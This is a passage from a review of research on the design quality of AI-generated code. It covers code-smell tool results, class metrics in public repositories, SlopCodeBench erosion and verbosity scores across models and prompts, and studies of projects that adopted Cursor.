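| CV builder | 26,798 | 217 | 8.1 | 231 | 8.6 |
| Learning platform | 27,720 | 199 | 7.2 | 383 | 13.8 |
| Point of sale | 28,505 | 191 | 6.7 | 402 | 14.1 |

Among the ten applications, longer ones clearly tended to have more CodeScene issues, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between length and issue count. The correlation between length and CodeScene issue density was −0.44, which could easily be chance with so few applications, but it gives no sign that the code got worse as programs grew. For SonarQube, length had a correlation of 0.43 with the issue count and almost exactly zero with the density. These results do not directly test the proposed law, because the tools mostly check for problems within functions and files and can miss architectural ones.

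The most common issues CodeScene reported were duplicated code (383), complex methods (377) and large methods (171). SonarQube most often reported departures from a framework's recommended practices (1,128), followed by dead, duplicate or redundant code (397) and poor error handling (333). Nearly half of the framework issues (540) were a single warning, raised when a component built with React, a user-interface library, didn't declare what kind of data it expects. Adding those declarations would be tedious but wouldn't require a redesign.

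Some of the other issues would be harder to fix. The vocabulary app creates quizzes at three levels of difficulty using six methods that largely repeat one another, with about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones, so developers have to make any fix to the shared logic three times. In the CV builder, a file that should only handle requests for PDFs also contains the document layouts and has grown to 1,693 lines, including seven large methods. These cases resemble the manager classes and repeated calls that Zhu and colleagues found with a different AI system, language and detector. Kashif and colleagues could not check for scattered functionality or unstable dependencies as thoroughly, and they warn that their tools may have missed excessive coupling and unclear boundaries between modules.

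CodeScene flagged every function that SonarQube flagged as too complex. These made up 82 of the 133 issues that both tools found. Another 48 were functions with too many return statements, and three were functions that were too long. Both tools therefore caught the most complex functions, but CodeScene flagged many more. The gap was widest for length, where CodeScene reported 171 large methods and SonarQube only three. SonarQube's limit was 150 lines, and it often missed long functions in user-interface code. Someone who used only SonarQube might have concluded that Cursor rarely writes long functions.

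### What the densities can be compared with

Kashif and colleagues conclude that applications like these may not meet industrial standards, but they measured no industrial code. They also cite earlier research that found duplication and poor error handling among the most common problems in human-written software. Without human-written versions of the ten applications, we can't tell whether 7.7 or 18.8 issues per thousand lines is high or low, or whether the most common categories are typical of AI.

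Densities from other studies are a poor substitute. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, Da Mota and Gama (2026) tested three services that build web applications from a description. They gave each service the same prompt, for an app that records wildlife sightings in a park. Each service built the app three times, and the researchers ran SonarQube on the results.

| Service | Total lines | Issues | Per 1,000 lines |
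|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | 17,081 | 390 | 22.8 |
| v0 | 27,583 | 254 | 9.2 |
| Replit | 48,411 | 463 | 9.6 |

Replit had the most issues, but Lovable had by far the highest issue density. Replit's low density is partly an artifact, because about 60% of its lines were duplicates, which can lower density by inflating the line count. More than half of Lovable's issues came from one rule about outdated functions. Without that rule, its density would be about 10.9. Lovable's three attempts also differed widely, with 59, 164 and 167 issues in programs of nearly equal length. Zhu and colleagues had only one program per prompt, so they couldn't separate this kind of variation from the effect of the requirements.

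Three other studies from 2026 include human code, but none ran a smell detector on complete applications from both people and agents. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Agents received a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and had to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 originals ranged from small command-line tools to large systems such as the database SQLite. None of the nine models fully reproduced any of them, so the comparison of structure covers the 207 attempts, on 88 programs, that passed at least 75% of the hidden tests.

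The median attempt had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The researchers compared functions for four of the models.

| | Number of functions, compared with the original | Average function length, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 116% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 146% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 162% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 108% |

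Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also used fewer classes than students in the Kalah study, so this habit is not limited to tiny programs. But the comparison doesn't clearly favor either side. Some of the missing code would have implemented behavior that the attempts lacked, and half of the attempts in the study used a different programming language from the original. The originals had also grown over years, while the agents were writing a first version for tests that checked only behavior. MetaGPT and Cursor divided their applications into many more files when people asked for modules or planned the work by feature.

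Agents' code can also be simpler than human-written code. In *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?*, Adnan, Esposito and colleagues (2026) studied applications made up of small programs called microservices. They removed individual services from four existing systems and had agents write 144 replacements. The replacements by Claude Code and Codex were about as long as the originals but had 20% to 30% lower cyclomatic and cognitive complexity.

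Part of that advantage may come from missing behavior, as with the short functions that leave out checks. Services that the agents wrote inside the existing system passed on average only 47% to 76% of the original unit tests, depending on the agent and prompt. Services they wrote from requirements alone passed 81% to 98% of a different set of tests, which checked only whether other services could use the new one. The study measured size and complexity but not design smells, so the simpler services could still be badly structured.

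Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, measured architectural smells in established projects. They compared 74 Java projects that had started using coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them when selected. Relative to the comparison group, the adopters' code grew by 12.8% over about six months, but their number of architectural smells rose by only 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from an 8% fall to an 11% rise. Unstable dependencies rose by 5.8%, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for testing several smells.

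Smell density therefore fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam don't count this as an improvement, because the existing smells remained while the amount of code grew. Their result shows that projects can grow with AI assistance without a proportional increase in architectural smells, at least at first. However, these projects already had a structure before developers started using agents, whereas MetaGPT's agents had to create one.

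## AI-written classes and functions in public repositories

When developers use AI in an established project, most of the code it writes has to fit into existing classes and modules. Public repositories contain a lot of this code alongside human-written code from the same project, so researchers can compare the two under similar conditions once they have identified which code is AI-written.

### How researchers identify AI-written code

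The simplest sign that code is AI-written is a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT". Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool and found 82,413 candidate files in February 2024. This method only finds files whose developers chose to mention the tool, and those developers may not be typical. The comment also doesn't show where the AI's code ends, and it can stay in the file after people have rewritten everything below it.

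Commit signatures are more precise. Many coding agents sign each commit (a saved set of changes) by naming themselves as co-author in its message. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) uses these signatures to compare the code immediately before and after each AI commit, which separates the problems AI introduced from those that were already there.

But *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that anyone can type a co-author line, and that Git, the system that records commits, doesn't verify it. Software can also add one by mistake. According to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*, a March 2026 change to the code editor VS Code credited GitHub Copilot on commits by developers who hadn't used it. Microsoft later reversed the change.

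Missing signatures are probably the bigger problem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a computer-checked mathematical proof for which language models wrote all the code. Only 788 of the 2,778 commits (28%) carried any sign of AI authorship, because the early agents ran on people's own computers and committed under those people's names. Signatures can also disappear when a project combines several commits into one.

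Counts of AI code depend on which signs researchers look for and where they look. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) cites an analysis of fifteen large projects that looked for two kinds of signature and found AI involvement in under 1% of commits in the first half of 2026. The paper's own search of 5,682 repositories looked for four kinds of signal and found 4.13% over the same months. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, combines several detection methods but still treats its totals as lower bounds.

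The third clue is an agent's pull request, a proposed set of changes that maintainers can review before accepting. AIDev, a dataset behind several recent studies, labels pull requests as agent or human using signs such as the account name. The agent labels are fairly reliable, although people may have revised the code during review. The human labels are less reliable. *Agent or Human?* (2026) cites a finding that 5.0% of AIDev's 6,618 human pull requests contained explicit agent identifiers. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked 200 of the human pull requests and found that 5.5% showed AI authorship of the code or the description.

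Neither check can detect a developer who used AI privately and submitted the result as usual. *Agent or Human?* describes a pull request to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only provided autocompletion. The commits had no agent signature, so a dataset based on signatures would count them as human-written.

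Mislabelling AI code as human shrinks the measured difference in proportion to how common the mislabelling is. If 5% of the "human" code is really typical AI code and the AI labels are all correct, the measured gap is 95% of the true one, which hardly matters. If 40% is, the measured gap is only 60% of the true one. Nobody knows the hidden share in recent code. Using older human code mostly avoids the problem, but it means comparing code from different periods.

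The AI group can be unrepresentative too. In one project examined in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026), a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use, so a study of that project's AI code would largely reflect how one person uses AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents, also found that differences in quality between AI and human code varied by vendor.

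### Similar scores on most metrics

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, by Mao and colleagues (2026), is the broadest comparison of design in public repositories. They extended the comment search to collect 42,792 pieces of code that AI had probably written and 9,843 file snapshots. They compared these on 77 metrics with older human code of similar size, matched by language and repository. They conclude that the AI code was structurally similar to the human code.

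The study reports differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative value here means the human average was higher. In C++, human-written classes had deeper inheritance, with a *d* of −0.223, just past the threshold for a small difference.

An earlier version of the paper gives the average for each class metric by language.

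| | WMC | CBO | RFC | DIT | LCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++, AI | 15.8 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 0.21 | 41.3 |
| C++, human | 31.5 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 0.51 | 40.5 |
| Java, AI | 16.0 | 4.3 | 14.5 | 1.29 | 159.2 |
| Java, human | 15.1 | 5.0 | 14.1 | 1.30 | 155.6 |
| Python, AI | 10.1 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 1.27 | – |
| Python, human | 10.7 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 1.14 | – |

The rows are comparable only within a language, because Mao and colleagues used CK for Java and Understand for the other two languages, and these tools define several of the metrics differently. For instance, a Java LCOM of 159 is far outside the 0-to-1 scale, so it must be CK's unreliable plain version. The near tie in Java is therefore weak evidence about cohesion.

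In Java, AI-written and human-written classes barely differ, except that the AI classes have slightly lower coupling. Their inheritance depth is equal, whereas in the Kalah programs the models hardly used inheritance. The models may have had to use it here, because a new class in an existing Java project often has to extend one from a framework or an earlier developer.

In Python, AI-written classes were a little less complex and less coupled than human-written ones, but they had deeper inheritance and a 17% higher RFC (response for a class).

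The only large gaps are in C++, where human classes are twice as complex and almost four times as coupled as AI classes. Longer human classes could explain much of this, since the groups in this earlier version were not closely matched on size. Across all languages, AI files averaged 257 lines and human files 193.

In the same version, AI functions had an average cyclomatic complexity of 2.62, compared with 2.47 for human ones, a very small difference (*d* = 0.03). AI functions were also nested slightly more deeply (*d* = 0.17) and had 29% more tokens. In Improta and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, the models wrote functions about half as long as the human ones.

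A small *d* doesn't always mean a small difference. The 29% extra tokens give a *d* of only 0.009. Human-written functions averaged 95 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,682, which is only possible if a few of them were enormous. Dividing by such a wide spread makes almost any gap look negligible. The outliers also matter because a maintainer may spend more time on one huge function than on a hundred ordinary ones, and the most extreme functions in this sample were written by humans.

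### What matching on size hides

Matching on size is sensible because nearly every metric rises with length. But it also removes one of the main differences the Kalah study found, which was how authors divide a program into classes.

If AI systems generally put whole features into one class where people would use several, comparing classes of equal length could miss the difference. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's typical one-class Kalah program has 108 lines. A researcher would match it with a human class of about that length, which might be a well-designed class from a much larger program. If the two had a similar WMC, the comparison would show no difference. It would also leave out a student's version of Kalah with six small classes, because none of them is long enough.

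The earlier version of the paper allows a partial check because its groups differed in size. AI files contained 0.99 classes on average and human files 0.89. The classes were almost equally large, with 585 nodes for AI and 575 for humans in the tree a parser builds from the code. So there is no sign that AI wrote unusually large classes overall. But Java programmers normally give each main class its own file, so the number of classes per file can't show how many classes an author used for a feature. Measuring that would require comparing complete features instead of files or functions.

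Matching can also reveal differences that a pooled comparison hides. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examines 114,134 accepted pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Across all the repositories, agent and human pull requests changed test code almost equally often, at about 60%. Within the same repository and at equal size, agent pull requests had 1.65 times the odds of changing test code. Size should be held constant if we want to know whether AI writes worse code line for line, but not if we want to know whether it writes too much code or divides it badly.

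### Copied code and rewritten code

The AI code contained less duplication than the human code. In the earlier version of Mao and colleagues' paper, 18.7% of lines in AI files were duplicates, compared with 25.9% in human files. Nearly all of the gap came from lines that also appeared in other files. Duplication within a single file was rare in both groups, at 1.9% for AI and 1.7% for humans.

Mao and colleagues interpret the greater duplication in human code as a sign of reuse, such as shared templates and utilities. But duplication usually makes code harder to maintain, so the AI code did slightly better on this measure. Some of the gap may be due to age, since developers have had longer to copy from older files.

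Tools that look for matching text can't find a function that does the same job as an existing one but is written differently. For example, Kalah's `House` class already has a `removeAll` method that empties a house and returns the number of seeds. An AI agent that hadn't noticed it might add a method that does the same thing with different code.

```java
int takeSeeds() {
    int taken = 0;
    while (seeds > 0) {
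        seeds = seeds - 1;
        taken = taken + 1;
    }
    return taken;
}
```

The two methods always give the same result, but they share almost no text. If a later rule changes what happens when a house is emptied, a programmer who updates `removeAll` may not know that `takeSeeds` exists.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this kind of redundancy in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source framework for building AI agents. They used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. The similarity of two functions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is close to 1 when the model treats them as nearly the same. Each pull request's score is

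max<sub>*f*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> cos(*v*(*f*), *v*(*g*))

where *f* is any function the pull request adds, *g* is any function that was already in the project, and *v* gives the vector. In other words, the score is the similarity of the closest match between a new function and an old one. The researchers first removed functions that developers had only moved or renamed.

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents often write new code when they could have reused existing code. Agent pull requests had an average score of 0.287, compared with 0.153 for human ones. The difference was much smaller on conventional metrics. In a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests, agents added an average of 23.8 lines and people 23.0, and 85% of all file changes had a complexity score of zero.

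The score is biased upward for pull requests that add more functions, because it takes the maximum over all new functions. Suppose each new function has a 10% chance of closely resembling an old one. A pull request that adds one function has a 10% chance of a high score, while one that adds ten has a 65% chance. If agents add more functions per pull request than humans do, their pull requests will tend to score higher even if each function is no more redundant than a human one.

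The low averages also suggest that many pull requests scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they scored these. If every pull request with a new function scored 0.6 and the rest scored 0, averages of 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for humans would mean only that 48% of agent pull requests and 25% of human ones added a function. Analyzing individual functions would settle this. Two functions may also be similar without being redundant, for example if they read different files, and the researchers checked only ten results by hand. The finding is plausible, but one repository and this score only weakly support the claim that agents' code is almost twice as redundant.

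Huang and colleagues also used a language model to sort reviewers' comments into six emotions and a neutral category. Most comments on both agent and human pull requests were neutral, but those on agent pull requests expressed more joy and sadness, and those on human pull requests more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers suggest that AI code looks plausible enough for reviewers to relax and miss the redundancy.

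The study doesn't check whether reviewers reacted differently to the more redundant pull requests. The emotion scores came from the full Python sample, and the redundancy scores came from crewAI alone. People may also see less point in getting angry at an agent. The emotion model was trained on general English, so it could misread technical criticism as neutral.

### What developers complain about

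In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) collected problems that developers had blamed on AI-written code. The researchers searched for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations that contained code and an apology from the model, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

Keywords were again unreliable in the commit search. Of the 914 matches, 131 were no longer accessible and 68 were duplicates. Only 230 of the remaining 715 clearly fixed a problem in AI-written code. Many of the others fixed problems that an AI reviewer had reported. The conversations contained 453 exchanges about real mistakes.

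The result is a taxonomy of 87 types of issue, of which 11 concern maintainability and readability. Six of these are about code structure:

- duplicated or unneeded code
- overengineered solutions
- failure to use an available function or library
- drift from the project's original architecture
- changes that break other code
- a general need for cleanup

The other five types cover naming, style, unnamed numbers and logging. No type is specifically about coupling, cohesion or inheritance. Developers may notice the consequences of poor design, such as having to clean up the code, without describing the cause in the terms researchers use.

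Duplication came up 26 times, and half of the interviewees mentioned it. In one conversation, a developer complained that the model had rebuilt a viewer component inside another part of the program instead of reusing the existing one. Huang and colleagues tried to measure this behaviour, and here someone who knew the project confirmed it. In another conversation, ChatGPT shortened a long list of parameters but created an overlong method, so a check for only the original code smell would have counted the change as a success.

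Nineteen of the 20 interviewees raised maintainability or readability, yet the whole category accounts for only 11.8% of the recorded problems. Developers are more likely to blame AI in a commit message for a crash than for an awkward class, so the commits probably understate design problems. The study also doesn't compare AI code with human-written code, and eight interviewees thought that many AI faults resembled those people make. The taxonomy therefore shows what can go wrong with AI code, but not whether it goes wrong more often.

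### Why accepted code differs less than raw output

AI-written code in a repository is code that someone asked for, looked at, perhaps corrected or regenerated, and decided to keep. Sixteen of the 20 people interviewed by Tufano and colleagues had at some point given up completely on a solution from an AI tool. A sample of accepted code would leave out these abandoned solutions, which a benchmark would include.

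Suppose 30% of AI drafts and 10% of human drafts have a serious design flaw, and authors and reviewers fix four out of five flaws before accepting the code. Then 6% of accepted AI code and 2% of accepted human code is flawed, and the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 4. Metrics for the accepted code would not reflect most of the original difference or the work of removing it.

The taxonomy suggests that this filter catches some problems better than others.

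| | Share of the 453 exchanges | Share of the 230 fixing commits |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 12% (54) | 3% (7) |
| Duplicated or unneeded code | 2% (9) | 3% (7) |
| Inadequate error handling | 0.2% (1) | 5% (12) |

Incorrect algorithms were much more common in conversations than in commits. Tufano and colleagues think this is because developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. Duplication was about equally common in both, and poor error handling appeared almost only in commits, after the code had entered a project. The counts are small, and the search for apologies favoured mistakes that users notice immediately. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a developer who tests a new function will see that it gives the wrong answer but not that a similar function exists elsewhere in the project.

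Factors other than filtering could also help explain the small differences. Developers may give AI the tasks it handles well, and an existing project settles many design questions before the model starts. People may also have edited the AI code before researchers collected it. Each of these would make accepted AI code more like the human code around it, even if the same model would design a new program badly.

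Mao and colleagues' results are more relevant to a team that reviews its code carefully than results from raw AI output. They are less relevant to someone who accepts whatever an agent writes, because that person skips the review. Even in their sample, the AI-written and human-written code was similar only in structure at one point in time, since commits involving AI needed more follow-up changes than human ones.

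## How structure changes as AI-written code is extended

AI-written code can look much like the surrounding human code when it is first added to a project and still be a poor base for later changes. Researchers can detect this only by following the same code over time.

### Agents that build on their own code

SlopCodeBench, the benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, has 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. At a problem's first checkpoint, an agent receives a specification and writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own files from the previous checkpoint. It has no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its past design decisions from the code.

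In one problem, the code search tool mentioned earlier, the agent first builds a version that searches Python files for exact text or text patterns. It then adds support for JavaScript and C++, search by grammatical structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. If the agent spreads assumptions about Python throughout the first version, it has to find and rework them at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. Keeping them in one place lets it support each new language mostly by adding code instead of changing what it already wrote.

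The specifications describe only what the program accepts and outputs, which leaves the agent free to choose the functions, classes and files. The agent never sees the tests, because they might hint at a design. The researchers never replace an agent's code with a better version between checkpoints, so a bad early decision stays in the program until the agent corrects it.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models using a basic prompt that asked only for a program meeting the specification. No model solved any problem from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later checkpoint of a problem. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests for the current checkpoint 66.8% of the time. Most of the structural measurements therefore come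 from programs that only partly work.

### Erosion and verbosity

The benchmark's main measure of structure is a form of concentration that Orlanski and colleagues call structural erosion. Each function has a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity with its length:

mass = complexity × √lines

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
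|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only function A is above the limit, so erosion is 200 / 237, or 0.84. If a programmer splits A into four functions, each with a complexity of at most 6, erosion falls to 0 even though the program makes the same decisions.

As with the god-class rule, a small change near the limit can have a large effect. If A instead had a complexity of 10 and 25 lines, erosion would be 0. One more branch would raise A's complexity to 11 and its mass to 55, and erosion would rise to 55 / 92, or 0.60. Such jumps matter little in a program with hundreds of functions, but the benchmark's programs start small.

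Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A line is wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable used only once or a loop that rebuilds a list where a built-in function would do. A line is duplicated if it belongs to a block with the same structure as another block. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 30 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 70 / 200, or 0.35.

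### What happened as the programs grew

Between the first and last checkpoints, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of each program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69. Both averages would rise with program size anyway, so erosion, which is measured as a share, is better evidence that the structure changed.

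Claude Opus 4.7 produced a clear example in a command-line program for managing resources. At the first checkpoint, the program's `main` function used Python's standard library to read the user's settings. By the eighth, the agent had replaced this with its own code, which in simplified form looks like this:

```python
elif arg == "--role":
    role = args[i + 1]
    i = i + 2
elif arg.startswith("--role="):
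    role = arg.split("=", 1)[1]
    i = i + 1
```

The two branches handle two ways of typing the same setting. The agent wrote a nearly identical pair for each of seven settings and never moved the shared logic into a helper function. Over the eight checkpoints, `main` grew from 38 lines to 240, its complexity rose from 13 to 92, and its mass increased about eighteenfold. The agent probably kept making these additions because each one was small and easy to make.

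Verbosity rose for a similar reason. The agents copied more code as they went on, so duplicated structure increased by 96%, while the density of the wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

The benchmark's data provide little evidence that eroded programs were harder for agents to extend correctly. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). Changing the complexity limit or the weight given to length made little difference. However, some checkpoints are much harder than others, which could hide a real effect, and three to eight checkpoints may be too few for bad structure to cause failures.

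### Are human repositories a fair comparison?

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 Python repositories. They sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history and treated them like checkpoints.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion higher at the end than at the start | 77% | 53% |
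| Verbosity higher at the end than at the start | 75.5% | 68% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

Agent code was therefore 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose on average. But people have maintained the human projects, often for years, while the agents' programs are new and unreviewed. The programs also do different jobs. The benchmark consists of command-line tools and web services, which have to read a request and choose among many actions, and such code easily ends up in one long function. The human repositories include scientific libraries and web frameworks, which may divide more naturally into small functions.

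Some well-known human-written projects also have high scores. The scientific libraries SciPy and scikit-learn have erosion scores of 0.44 and 0.41. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity score of 0.45, above the agents' average, because it contains a separate implementation for each family of models. Such duplication can be reasonable if developers want to change one implementation without touching the others.

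The verbosity comparison is also biased against agents, because Orlanski and colleagues based their rules for wasteful patterns partly on code they had seen agents write. The rules are therefore good at catching agents' bad habits but may miss those more typical of people. The erosion formula doesn't have this bias.

The growth rates per step are the weakest part of the comparison, because a checkpoint and a step between sampled commits can cover very different amounts of change. A checkpoint always adds substantial new behavior, and even at the last one the agents changed a number of lines equal to about 30% of the program. A step between samples covers about 100 commits in a repository with 3,000 commits, but may include only a typo correction in a repository with 30.

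The size of the existing code also affects how fast erosion rises. Suppose a program has an erosion of 0.3 and someone adds code with an erosion of 0.7. Overall erosion rises by 0.12 if the new code makes up 30% of the program's mass, but by only 0.004 if it makes up 1%. The new code is equally bad in both cases, yet the first program appears to deteriorate 30 times as fast. Agents' erosion could therefore be growing five times as fast per step largely because their programs are small.

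The direction of change is a fairer comparison than the amount because it depends less on the size of the steps. Erosion rose in 77% of agent runs but in only 53% of human repositories, close to the 50% expected if increases and decreases were equally likely. This supports the claim that agents pile logic into existing functions more than human developers do over a project's history. The gap is much smaller for verbosity, which rose in 75.5% of agent runs and 68% of human repositories, so most human projects also became more repetitive.

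Unlabelled AI code in the repositories probably doesn't affect these results much. Among 321 projects with enough commits before and after January 2024, the median project's erosion was only 0.014 higher afterwards, and its verbosity 0.002 higher.

### Prompts lower the level more than the growth

The comparison also depends on how people instruct the agents. Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt listed bad habits to avoid, including god functions, deep nesting and long chains of conditions. The "plan-first" prompt asked for a plan, a simple solution and then a cleanup.

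| | Basic prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, erosion | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4, erosion | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5, erosion | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, all tests passed | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4, all tests passed | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5, all tests passed | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, code from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was less eroded than the average human repository (0.28 and 0.21 against 0.34) and only slightly more verbose. The headline figure of 2.0 times the erosion therefore applies to agents that weren't asked for good structure. However, the prompt overlaps with the measurements, because it tells agents to avoid god functions and single-use variables, which are part of what the researchers count. An agent can also lower its erosion score by splitting up long functions, even if the pieces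 don't make sense on their own.

With either prompt, the programs started out cleaner, but erosion and verbosity kept rising at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoint when it was given the anti-slop prompt.

The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. They may also have made the programs less correct, but the evidence for a trade-off between structure and correctness is thin. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% of 196 checkpoints. A few early mistakes that carried forward could explain that difference of 11 checkpoints. The plan-first prompt slightly raised the share of checkpoints where each model passed the core tests.

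### Models released since May 2026

In the original tests with the basic prompt, average erosion ranged from 0.49 for GPT-5.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. Models that passed more tests did not always write better-structured code. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate on the core tests, 67.3%, but its erosion was 0.75.

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, had added these newer models to its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard by November 2026. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

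| Model | Effort | All tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GLM 5.3 | Extra high | 12.2% | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
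| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Verbosity has improved the most. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.16, below the human average of 0.19, while most of the older models scored above 0.40. Erosion has not improved as much, and every newer model is well above the human average of 0.34. All three models with two effort settings had lower erosion at the higher setting, so some of the complex functions seem to come from agents stopping before they have tidied up the code.

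The leaderboard doesn't list which prompt each run used. GPT-5.4 appears three times, with scores that match its results for the three prompts, so a newer model's low score could also come from a prompt that asked for clean code. The verbosity measure has also changed, so verbosity scores are comparable only within one version. An earlier version of the leaderboard by Snorkel AI gave Claude Opus 4.6 a verbosity of 0.318, and the later one gives 0.438 for what appears to be the same run.

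### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* covers real projects, where people could reject or fix what the AI wrote, unlike in benchmarks, where nobody reads the agents' code. The researchers found 806 GitHub projects with a settings file for Cursor. Most of these files were added between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched these projects with 1,380 others that had the same main language and a similar activity history but no such file. They then ran SonarQube on every project for each month from January 2024 to August 2025.

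The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. A simple before-and-after comparison would also attribute to Cursor any growth that would have happened without it. Suppose the adopters' average complexity rises from 1,000 to 1,500, while that of the comparison projects rises from 800 to 1,000. The comparison projects grew by 25%, so without Cursor we would expect the adopters to reach 1,250. Their actual figure is 20% above this, and the researchers would attribute that difference to Cursor.

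The comparison is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Cursor. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the months before adoption.

| | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| SonarQube warnings | +30% |
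| Total cognitive complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) |

Adopters added several times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity were still there six months after adoption, when the month-by-month estimates end.

Much of this could come from the projects having more code. In a second model, which adjusts for codebase size and each project's situation in the previous month, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by 9%. The researchers conclude that Cursor added warnings mainly by adding code, and that its code was inherently more complex.

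Adjusting for code size alone doesn't explain the gap between the 42% and 9% estimates, because the paper lists lines of code among the adjustments in both analyses. The second model also adjusts for the previous month's complexity, which already includes some of Cursor's effect, so its 9% estimate probably understates the lasting increase. Both analyses found an increase in complexity, but the size of the effect for equal amounts of code remains uncertain.

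Larsen and Moghaddam used a similar study design on Java projects and found that architectural smells barely increased after teams adopted agents. The two results are compatible if the added complexity is mostly inside functions, as it was in SlopCodeBench, rather than in the dependencies between modules.

The model also links higher complexity to slower development afterwards. But complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out the speed gained from Cursor, and it rose far less than that. The researchers suspect that many developers simply became frustrated and stopped using the tool.

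Several checks suggest that Cursor caused the increases in warnings and complexity. The increases were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings made at least 80% of the commits. They were smaller but still present when the researchers looked only at active months. But a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large and complicated, and matching on past activity can't rule that out. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. The typical adopter was a small project, with a median of three contributors and 209 commits, so the results may not apply to a large team with strict code review.

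### How many AI-introduced issues survive

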